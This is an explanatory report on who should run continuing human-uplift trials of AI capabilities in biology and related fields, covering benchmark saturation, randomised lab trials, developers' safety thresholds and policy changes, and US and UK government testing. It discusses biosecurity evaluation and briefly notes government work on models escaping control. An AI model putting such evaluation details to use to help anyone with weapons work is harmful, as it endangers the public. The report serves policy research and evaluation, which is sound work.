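# Who should run continuing trials of what AI can do in biology, robotics and other specialised fields

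## What these trials are and what running them involves

A capability trial is an experiment that measures what an AI system can do, or help people do, in a practical task such as keeping cells alive in a laboratory or getting a robot arm to fit a part. Researchers want such trials because AI models now outscore specialists on many written biology tests, but those scores don't show what a person with access to the model could do in a laboratory.

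The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical virology, with a focus on working out why an experiment has failed. Virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI reasoning across the sciences. In April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind it. Yet *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that access to large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) did not significantly raise the share of novices who finished the core work in a real laboratory. One explanation the paper offers is that experts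 write the test questions. An expert's question already contains a good deal of expertise, because the expert has picked out the detail that matters and named it correctly, whereas a novice may not know that anything has gone wrong.

### The terms, with an invented example

Suppose an association of locksmiths worries that chatbots will help burglars. It could write 100 questions about locks and put them to every new model. This would be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or computer tasks scored the same way for every model. The association could run it in an afternoon and learn how much each model knows about locks, but not whether anybody can open a door with a model's help.

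To find that out, it recruits 200 people who have never picked a lock and gives each of them the same lock, the same tools and one evening. A coin toss sends about half of them to a room with internet access and the rest to a room with internet access and a chatbot. This is a randomised controlled trial. Because chance decides who gets the chatbot, people with nimble fingers are unlikely to all end up in the same room, and a large difference between the rooms probably comes from the chatbot. Suppose each room holds 100 people, and 20 succeed without the chatbot and 30 with it. The uplift, meaning how much better people do with the AI system than with other resources, is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also compare people using AI with people using only the internet, but on biology tasks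 done on a computer. People often use the word "uplift" more loosely. In the post *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher objects that most discussion of AI in biology still treats uplift as a benchmark score.

The association also needs a threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what means and by which steps. Its burglar might be an untrained opportunist with cheap tools and one evening, who has to choose a house, open the door and get away. The trial covers only how that burglar opens the door. It gives no information about a professional who consults a chatbot about a bank vault. A capability trial doesn't need volunteers, since the association could connect the model to a robot arm and count the locks it opens.

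### The argument for harder tests

The best-known argument for moving from written tests towards practical ones predates most of these results. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an August 2024 essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti asked what evidence would convince the head of an AI company that a model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon.

He went through the available tests in order of difficulty. A model that does well on Biology Olympiad questions may only be repeating what anyone could look up, so experts can write questions whose answers can't be found with a search engine. The British government's AI institute had done so, and the best models matched biology PhD students who spent an hour on each question with internet access. But laboratory work also involves adapting a procedure to particular equipment and finding out why it fails.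 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for science, had tested models on these skills and found them well below a PhD researcher, so at that point the executive could release the model without worrying. Next year's model might pass that test, but a layperson still might not know what to ask or might lack the practical skill to follow the answer. Testing that would require observing laypeople in a laboratory.

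Righetti argued that failing an easy test suggests a model is probably safe, but passing one doesn't prove it is dangerous, because a sceptic can always name a further obstacle. Companies had been responding by making the tests slightly harder each time. He feared that by 2025 or 2026 models would match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly steps, such as halting development. He proposed first deciding what test would persuade people, and suggested a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with the internet alone. Each would get $50,000, access to a secure laboratory fitted out like one in a garage, and perhaps three months. If that proved impractical or unethical, he wanted people to agree in advance on another test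 hard enough that a pass would clearly call for action.

The argument is sound about what a pass shows but somewhat overstates what a failure shows. A model can fail because the testers did not get the best out of it. Righetti noted that FutureHouse let its human participants use tools and gave the models none. He also cited a Google security team that saw the score on one class of software flaw rise from 2% to 71% with a newer model and better tooling. Practical trials have the same problem. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and one warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on pathways nobody studied. The essay also does not set the most important number, the success rate that would justify drastic action. Righetti asked whether 5% would be alarming enough or whether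 it would take 50%, and did not settle on either.

### What has happened to the benchmarks

Righetti's forecast about timing held up. In a follow-up published in February by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, he wrote that companies could until recently point to models scoring below experts as a reason to discount the risk, but that models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) later reported that all 13 models it covered scored between 48.3% and 61% on a test of laboratory methods for dangerous human pathogens, against an expert reference of 31%. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) went beyond question-and-answer tests and gave three molecular biology tasks to biologists and to AI agents, meaning models that can run software and search the web. The biologists worked for a total of 175 hours and averaged between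 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1. Every model outperformed the median expert on every task.

Benchmarks can still rank models, since a top score of 61% leaves plenty of room between them, but they no longer offer the reassurance that models do worse than experts. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, found that many benchmark tasks no longer yield information, but a harder group still separates models, and recent gains fall mostly in that group. Some new benchmarks remain difficult. In *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), which covers the analysis of pathogen genomes for public health, no AI agent got more than about half the tasks right. The agents usually picked suitable tools but then chose the wrong thresholds or reference data, or ran the correct analysis and misread the result.

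Still, harder questions will not restore the old reassurance for long. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies. It found that the publicly described benchmarks had all saturated quickly, including those meant to test practical laboratory skill, and that the implications for real risk remained uncertain. Experts also have to write the questions and check the answers, and SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* points out that they cannot do this once models surpass the best of them. One of its suggestions is to ask models to predict the outcome of original experiments, which somebody then has to carry out in a laboratory.

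### What a trial demands

Running a trial with people is more like doing medical research than marking an exam. A team has to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval, recruit and train volunteers, supervise them for days or weeks and score their work, preferably without knowing which of them had access to the AI. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

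Some problems are specific to AI trials. Participants in the comparison group can open a chatbot on a phone, whereas those in a drug trial would struggle to get the drug. Researchers therefore block websites, issue restricted laptops or offer an amnesty afterwards to anyone who admits to cheating. The model can also change during the trial. One interviewee described a model refusing more requests after an update, with the earlier version no longer available. Volunteers always know whether they have an AI system, so their expectations may affect the results. Results also depend on how skilled they are with AI. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used such tools, but more among the same people six months later.

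### What "continuing" adds

Tests before a product launch have to be finished in the time the launch schedule allows. SecureBio had access to the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which was long enough for its benchmarks and about 22 hours of conversation between its scientists and the models, but too short for a laboratory trial. Righetti's METR post puts the usual gap between the end of training and planned deployment at days or a few weeks, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks.

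A continuing trial repeats the same experiment on a fixed schedule as new models appear. If the locksmiths find an uplift of 10 points in March, they know the chatbot helps a little. If they find 25 points in September with the same lock, the same tools and the same kind of volunteer, they know the help is growing and roughly how fast. A fixed schedule also means that nobody can time the test to suit a launch. SecureBio already does something similar with benchmarks, publishing a dashboard of scores that covers more than three years and nine companies. For trials, Righetti proposed a round perhaps twice a year. Between rounds, each new model would be tested on benchmarks, and the trial results would be used to check what the benchmark scores mean. Where decision-makers need constant evidence, he imagined a "continuous" version that recruits new participants as each model comes out.

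His proposal requires that the developer still be able to tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem months after release. This is possible for a model that people reach through a company's servers, but not for one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and keep.

Results are also hard to compare from one round to the next. People get better at using AI, and the ordinary internet fills up with AI tools, so the comparison group changes too. One of the practitioners in Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, because a drifting reference point can hide a large change in absolute ability. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know whether a change came from a better model or a more skilful public, though the cause may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the danger is growing. Giving one group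 an older model in each round would be a sensible precaution. Righetti notes that most of the cost of a trial is fixed, and that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

### The jobs, and who might hold them

The question of who should be "responsible" for such trials covers at least eight jobs. In the lock example, they are as follows.

| Job | What it means for the locksmiths |
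|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Deciding that untrained opportunists, rather than professionals, are the worry |
| Paying | Covering the staff, the rooms, the locks and the volunteers' time |
| Designing | Fixing the lock, the time limit, the number of volunteers and what the comparison group may use |
| Supplying the model | Providing a particular version, with or without its safeguards, and keeping it unchanged |
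| Running the trial | Recruiting, supervising, preventing cheating and scoring |
| Interpreting | Judging whether 10 points is a lot, and for which burglars |
| Publishing | Deciding which details come out, and when |
| Acting on the result | Changing the chatbot, restricting access to it, or leaving it alone |

Four kinds of organisation could run these trials. Developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments work through specialist bodies, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models with access the developer grants. Independent research groups are non-profit or university teams that choose their own questions and work without a developer's invitation.

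*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) lists twenty organisations that already do or fund such work, not counting the developers. An organisation can fall into different categories on different projects. SecureBio, for example, tested GPT-5.5 before release as a third-party evaluator, and it also builds benchmarks on questions it chooses itself.

Several organisations can share the eight jobs. In the trial that Hong and colleagues reported, the research group Active Site ran the trial, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, funded it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI supplied the models. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and each had one representative on an advisory board of outside experts that authorised publication. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*,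 the Forecasting Research Institute then helped interpret the outcome by comparing it with what people had predicted.

A research group cannot alter a company's model in response to a trial's result. In the METR post, Righetti advised developers to build safeguards before a trial reveals an urgent need for them, and to think beforehand about which results would lead them to use those safeguards.

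## The case for AI developers running the trials

AI developers already test their own models for biological risk before major releases, under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. The first frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all followed a pattern described as an if-then commitment in a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. If a model has a named dangerous capability, the developer must have protections in place, and must delay release or further training until it does. The primer's example of such a capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Capability trials help the developer tell whether a model is near the tripwire.

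The first argument for developers running the trials is that they have access to a model while it is still in training. Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Mythos 5.1 saved during training, including an earlier one without the usual safeguards, according to the model's September 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model). Testers need a version without the usual safeguards because a refusal can look like a lack of ability. Participants in RAND's 2024 trial of attack planning used public models and ran into refusals. For its own trial that year, OpenAI gave participants a research version with fewer guardrails.

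Developers also employ many of the people who know how to get the best performance from a model, and the Carnegie Endowment recommends giving testers with this skill enough time and resources.

A developer can also act on the result immediately. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and theft of the model.

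Another argument is that, in fairness, a company profiting from a hazard should pay to measure it. But this argument is only about who pays, since a developer can fund a trial that somebody else runs.

### What the developers have run

The trial behind the Opus 4 decision was small. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The comparison group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

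In tests Anthropic described in March 2025, novices with Claude did slightly better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The company was less confident about Opus 4. Its *System card* (2025) combined the trial with benchmarks and red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get dangerous help from the model, and concluded that ASL-3 levels of uplift were possible. Each group had so few people that one unusually able participant can change the average a good deal.

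As the models improved, Anthropic recruited people with more training. In November 2025, it ran a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 in which PhD-level participants planned the reconstruction of a virus. Those with the model did 1.97 times as well as those with the internet alone. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers two more biology trials.

The next trial, for Claude Mythos Preview, included the older Opus 4.6 for comparison. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card, reports that people made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Another account of the card gives a narrower gap, 0.37 against 0.64, and reports that the judges considered none of the plans fully viable.

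These effects are large, but they were measured in written plans. They do not contradict the weaker result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which used novices and older models. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with experts.

OpenAI's 2024 trial had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but OpenAI did not find the effect statistically significant. In December 2025 it published laboratory work on how far a model could improve existing procedures, including one for copying DNA. This is practical evidence about speeding up research, but it doesn't show what an untrained person could do with the model. OpenAI has also used benchmarks, and in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 it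 reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 43.8% on questions about fixing laboratory procedures, compared with 54% for experts.

Other developers have published less. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at seven developers and listed none for any except Anthropic. The list omits OpenAI's 2024 trial and a trial with novices that Meta mentioned, without giving results, when it released Llama 4.

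### The evidence behind the latest classifications

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

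Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it admits that it is hard to be fully confident either way. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the company's warning mark of 0.80 for each. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average.

Anthropic relied much more on human judgement for CB-2. A panel of specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that only a world-leading expert could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Reviewers found errors of scale, figures that turned out to be guesses and few original ideas. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses kept the model below CB-2. It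 published the rating scales and individual scores but not the scenarios.

Another exercise suggests the opposite. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Frontier Design and Anthropic both concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

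CB-2 is about whether a model can replace scarce expertise, so this result is some evidence against Anthropic's classification. It isn't enough to overturn the classification, because there were only five teams, the task was defensive and on paper, and an ordinary specialist is not one of the world's leading experts. But Anthropic's explanation of why the model falls short relies mainly on the opinions of a small panel.

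Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods, but none of the human exercises whose results it describes for Mythos 5.1 had a comparison group working without the model, so the uplift was estimated by experts rather than measured.

Later the same month, Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5, again assigning CB-1 but not CB-2. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), this was because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards it had used for two earlier releases, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The comparison with Mythos 5.1 is reasonable, but any mistake in assessing that model carries over to Opus 5.5.

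The margin may also be small. In June, in the card reproduced as *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic named Frontier Design and METR among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access for its capability tests, under an unpaid agreement. It examined whether the model would speed up AI research, but not whether it would help with biology.

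### Setting both the test and the pass mark

A developer that runs its own trials chooses the tasks, the experts, the scoring and the threshold, and it loses money if the result calls for stricter safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. False alarms turn away legitimate customers, so a company has a reason to prefer a finding that it needs fewer blocks.

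No public evidence shows that Anthropic has skewed a result for this reason, and assuming CB-1 without proof was the cautious choice. But outsiders have little to check the CB-2 decision against, because it depends on what counts as "functionally" replacing an expert, and Anthropic both wrote and applied that definition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the recent changes to its policy. The revision may well have improved a poor definition, but it also means that the company can change the threshold between one model and the next.

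A developer may also fail to give its own model a fair chance to show its ability. One of the automated tests for CB-2 is an RNA design task that 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology have also taken. They had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and could use up to one million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The model might have scored higher with more tokens. Anthropic could have tried larger allowances and published how the score changed.

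The more serious problem is that a developer needs evidence only until it has made its own decision. Anthropic says that it may omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, since the result is unlikely to change its assessment, and that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching protections are in place. Both policies make sense for a company deciding how to release a model, but other people still need the answer. A government considering rules for models that anyone can download would want to know how much help novices get, and a company that has already assumed the worst has little reason to pay to find out.

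### Why the results do not form a series

Anthropic's human tests have changed almost everything that a continuing trial would hold fixed. In 2025, contract workers planned how to acquire a weapon. Later that year, PhD-level participants planned how to reconstruct a virus, and by September 2026 biologists with expert helpers were working to protect a crop. Each change had a reason, since a task that everybody completes gives no information about the next model, but the changes mean that nobody can use the results to measure how fast uplift has grown.

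The benchmarks have changed too. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 against 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 against 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and it is probably right, but a small update still reversed the order of the two models.

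Comparing companies is harder still, because each mainly tests its own models with its own methods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5* (2026), complained that OpenAI's system card revealed relatively little, and proposed that all developers run every test that any of them runs. This would make benchmark results easier to compare, but it would multiply the cost of trials with people unless the companies shared participants.

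### Too little time before release

Developers can start trials before training ends, which gives them more time than the days or weeks Righetti described. In the Mythos 5.1 exercises, for example, participants generally used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic considered representative. The drawback is that the released model may be better than the version tested.

Some of the work can be done without the new model. The Carnegie Endowment suggested letting one group of participants consult a human expert by chat, as a stand-in for a future AI system, while a comparison group works without one. This would show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and developers could turn the conversations into quick tests for later models.

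Developers can also keep gathering evidence after release. Anthropic publishes risk reports covering all its models at the time, on a separate schedule from its launches, and it monitors how people use the models. In September 2026 it announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). A developer is well placed to gather this kind of evidence, which a laboratory trial with volunteers can't supply. It can show who asked for help and what they asked for, but without a comparison group it doesn't show how much the model helped them.

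### Promises that the company can rewrite

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development or deployment if it could not meet its own safety requirements. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the original form of that pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

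The person who led the revision defended it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He accepted significant responsibility for the change and acknowledged that Anthropic had made it easy to believe the company was binding itself to pause even if competitors did not. He thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and that the new risk reports and the move towards external review were improvements.

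He may be right about the requirements, since the company wrote the first version in 2023 without knowing what the models of 2026 would be like. But an if-then commitment is meant to constrain the company by fixing the consequence of a bad trial result in advance. If the company can change that consequence when a bad result becomes likely, the trial no longer constrains its decision, though it still provides information.

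Not every later revision loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints part of the company's board, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate provisions on how the company selects reviewers, when they work and what access they get.

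Outside review is the developers' best reply to the charge that they mark their own work. However, a reviewer who thinks three chemists are too few can say so but cannot recruit thirty more without a budget and a model to test. Anthropic has also disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological classification before the model's release. Embedded assessments, which give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, would go further than review.

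A developer can lend other organisations most of what makes it a good tester. Developers supplied the models for Hong and colleagues' trial, and a company could also lend a version of its model without safeguards, along with staff who know how to use it. The developer would still have to act on the result, but another organisation would interpret it.

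## The case for governments running the trials

Governments can address two complaints about developers' own trials. A government has no model to sell, so it loses no customers when a trial shows that a model needs stricter safeguards. It can also test several companies' unreleased models on the same task, whereas a developer can't test its rivals' unreleased models.

A government may also understand attackers better than anybody else. Most researchers must base their threat models on public information. An intelligence agency may know what training and equipment a real group has, or at which step an earlier plot failed. A trial team with that information could choose its volunteers and tasks to match. Governments also own secure laboratories where such a team could work. UK AISI already works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the British defence ministry, to assess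 what models can do in sciences with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to *Letter AI Security Institute*, a 2025 letter from the science department (DSIT).

Government trials are also more accountable, because officials who run a poor trial or hide a bad result have to answer to elected politicians, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners. Car safety is one example. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The same agency also designs the tests, interprets the results and acts on them. Neither the United States nor Britain has given one public body all these roles for AI.

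### The American arrangements

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic reached theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. CAISI's parent institute, NIST, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

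Developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and after a model's release. These arrangements would be useful for a continuing trial. However, NIST mentions no experiments with volunteers, and a small organisation could hardly have run 40 of those in the time, so most of the evaluations were probably tests on computers.

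A separate arrangement covers hacking. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). According to a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it.

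The order gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

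The order contains nothing equivalent for biology or robotics. A model could greatly help a virology laboratory and never become a covered frontier model, because the classified process measures only cyber capabilities. CAISI's agreements probably extend to biology, since they cover national security risks in general. But NIST's announcement does not mention robots, and it does not specify a biological threshold, an official who decides whether a model has crossed it, or a set period of access.

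### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It began testing in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its work covers chemistry and biology, hacking, models' ability to act alone or escape control, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society, but not robotics.

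UK AISI has good access to new models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Hansard's record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

UK AISI also has far more money than CAISI, which receives $10 million a year. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies that UK AISI receives roughly $80 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 24 October the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, and £100 million for a new national AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

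The government has not yet explained the new laboratory's remit in any detail, but the laboratory might be a suitable place to run continuing trials in biology. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. If the laboratory runs trials, it will be testing the products of companies that contribute to its work.

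UK AISI can commission work from outside organisations as well as use its own staff. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a human uplift study of hacking that AISI commissioned, looked at people below expert level. A government could commission a laboratory trial in the same way, choosing the question and paying for the work while a contractor recruited and supervised the volunteers.

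### What government laboratories have found

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for its work on nuclear weapons, ran the small trial described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey et al., 2025). The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly divided them into two groups of five. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use ChatGPT with o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

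Each volunteer had to make common laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The task took about three days, and each stage depended on the one before. Anyone who failed could try once more. The researchers used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to check whether the bacteria had produced proinsulin.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and ChatGPT |
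|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Product confirmed in the laboratory | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The paper's text mentions only one extra success in the internet group on the second attempt, but its records of individual participants show two, which fits the total of three.

The group with ChatGPT did better on every line, but with so few people this means little. The widest gap was on the first attempt, when four of the ten volunteers succeeded. If ChatGPT had made no difference and the same four would have succeeded in either group, there was about a 26% chance that at least three of them would be in the ChatGPT group. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistically significant results.

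The researchers also helped volunteers who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt. This let them see how people coped with the later stages, but an attacker working alone would have no such help, so the success rates are probably too high for both groups. The task was also too easy, which left little room to detect uplift.

The researchers' observations were more informative than the scores. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The volunteers also found the video and voice features distracting and mostly went back to text. The equipment problem seemed to disappear with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. These observations could help a developer decide which kinds of help to restrict, and a written test would be unlikely to reveal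 them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from these observations that uplift studies should give up formal hypothesis testing and aim for detailed description, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. This goes too far, because those differences are the reason to assign people at random and recruit more of them. A government that may restrict a product needs to know whether the effect is real, and a larger trial could record the same detail.

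They do suggest that the group with AI should have at least 100 people. An attacker who has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure will make about 100 attempts on average, so even a 1% chance of success matters. But this minimum is fairly weak, because if an outcome occurs 1% of the time, a group of 100 will miss it completely in about 37% of trials.

UK AISI has released less about its laboratory work. In its strongest published comparison, which concerns planning, people without expertise wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with those using only the internet. The 95% confidence interval presumably runs from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from chances, so if 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 in 100 with a model, with an interval from about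 41 to 66.

The institute also checked its scoring of AI-written instructions by having some of them carried out in a laboratory. It scores instructions out of 10, and anything below five lacks an essential component. Checking scores this way is a good use of a public laboratory, because the scoring method can then be used for many later models.

On practical work, the AI Security Institute reports only that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an AI model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It does not give the number of participants alongside this finding or say how many people succeeded without AI. The link between use and success also does not show that the model helped, because diligent people may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

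The published government trials do not yet match the independent trial that Hong and colleagues reported, which ran for eight weeks with 39 four-hour sessions. Governments may have run better trials in secret, but the public cannot judge those. No published trial has shown the benefit of classified threat information either. The Los Alamos team imagined an attacker working alone or nearly alone, a scenario anyone could have thought of without classified information.

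The public has not seen the promised comparison of developers either. UK AISI says its trends report describes general progress and is not meant to compare particular models or companies. The institute may make such comparisons privately for ministers, but buyers and foreign governments learn nothing from them.

### Access that companies can refuse

Both countries depend on the companies' consent. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticised the American order for this reason, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). BGR's lobbyists thought a voluntary framework was a workable start. CAISI's 40 evaluations suggest that companies have cooperated so far, but a company is most likely to withdraw when it expects a bad result, which is when a trial matters most.

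Getting the company's consent is a smaller problem for a continuing trial than for a test before launch, because anyone can use a model once it is on sale. A government could run its trial twice a year on publicly available models. It would still need the company's help to keep a model unchanged for several weeks and to obtain a version without safeguards, unless the model's weights can be downloaded.

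The 30 days in the American order would be too short for most laboratory trials, and Romero-Severson and colleagues do not think such trials are practical for every new model. They recommend one or more large experiments, possibly run by a consortium, to find out where a model helps, and then a benchmark based on the findings that can be run on each new model. This is close to Righetti's plan, and a government could pay for the large experiments, which would not need to finish before any particular model was launched.

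The bigger weakness is that a testing institute can only advise on what to do about its results, even though the government itself can change the law, which no research group can do. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that UK AISI's testing before release had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. That is a different kind of harm, and the institute had no power to prevent it, but her point also applies to biology. Unless ministers have decided beforehand how to respond to a bad result, it will be just one more piece of evidence for them to consider.

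### Priorities that change with the government

A continuing trial has to keep the same task and schedule for years, and governments are bad at this. CAISI's recent history is an extreme case. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

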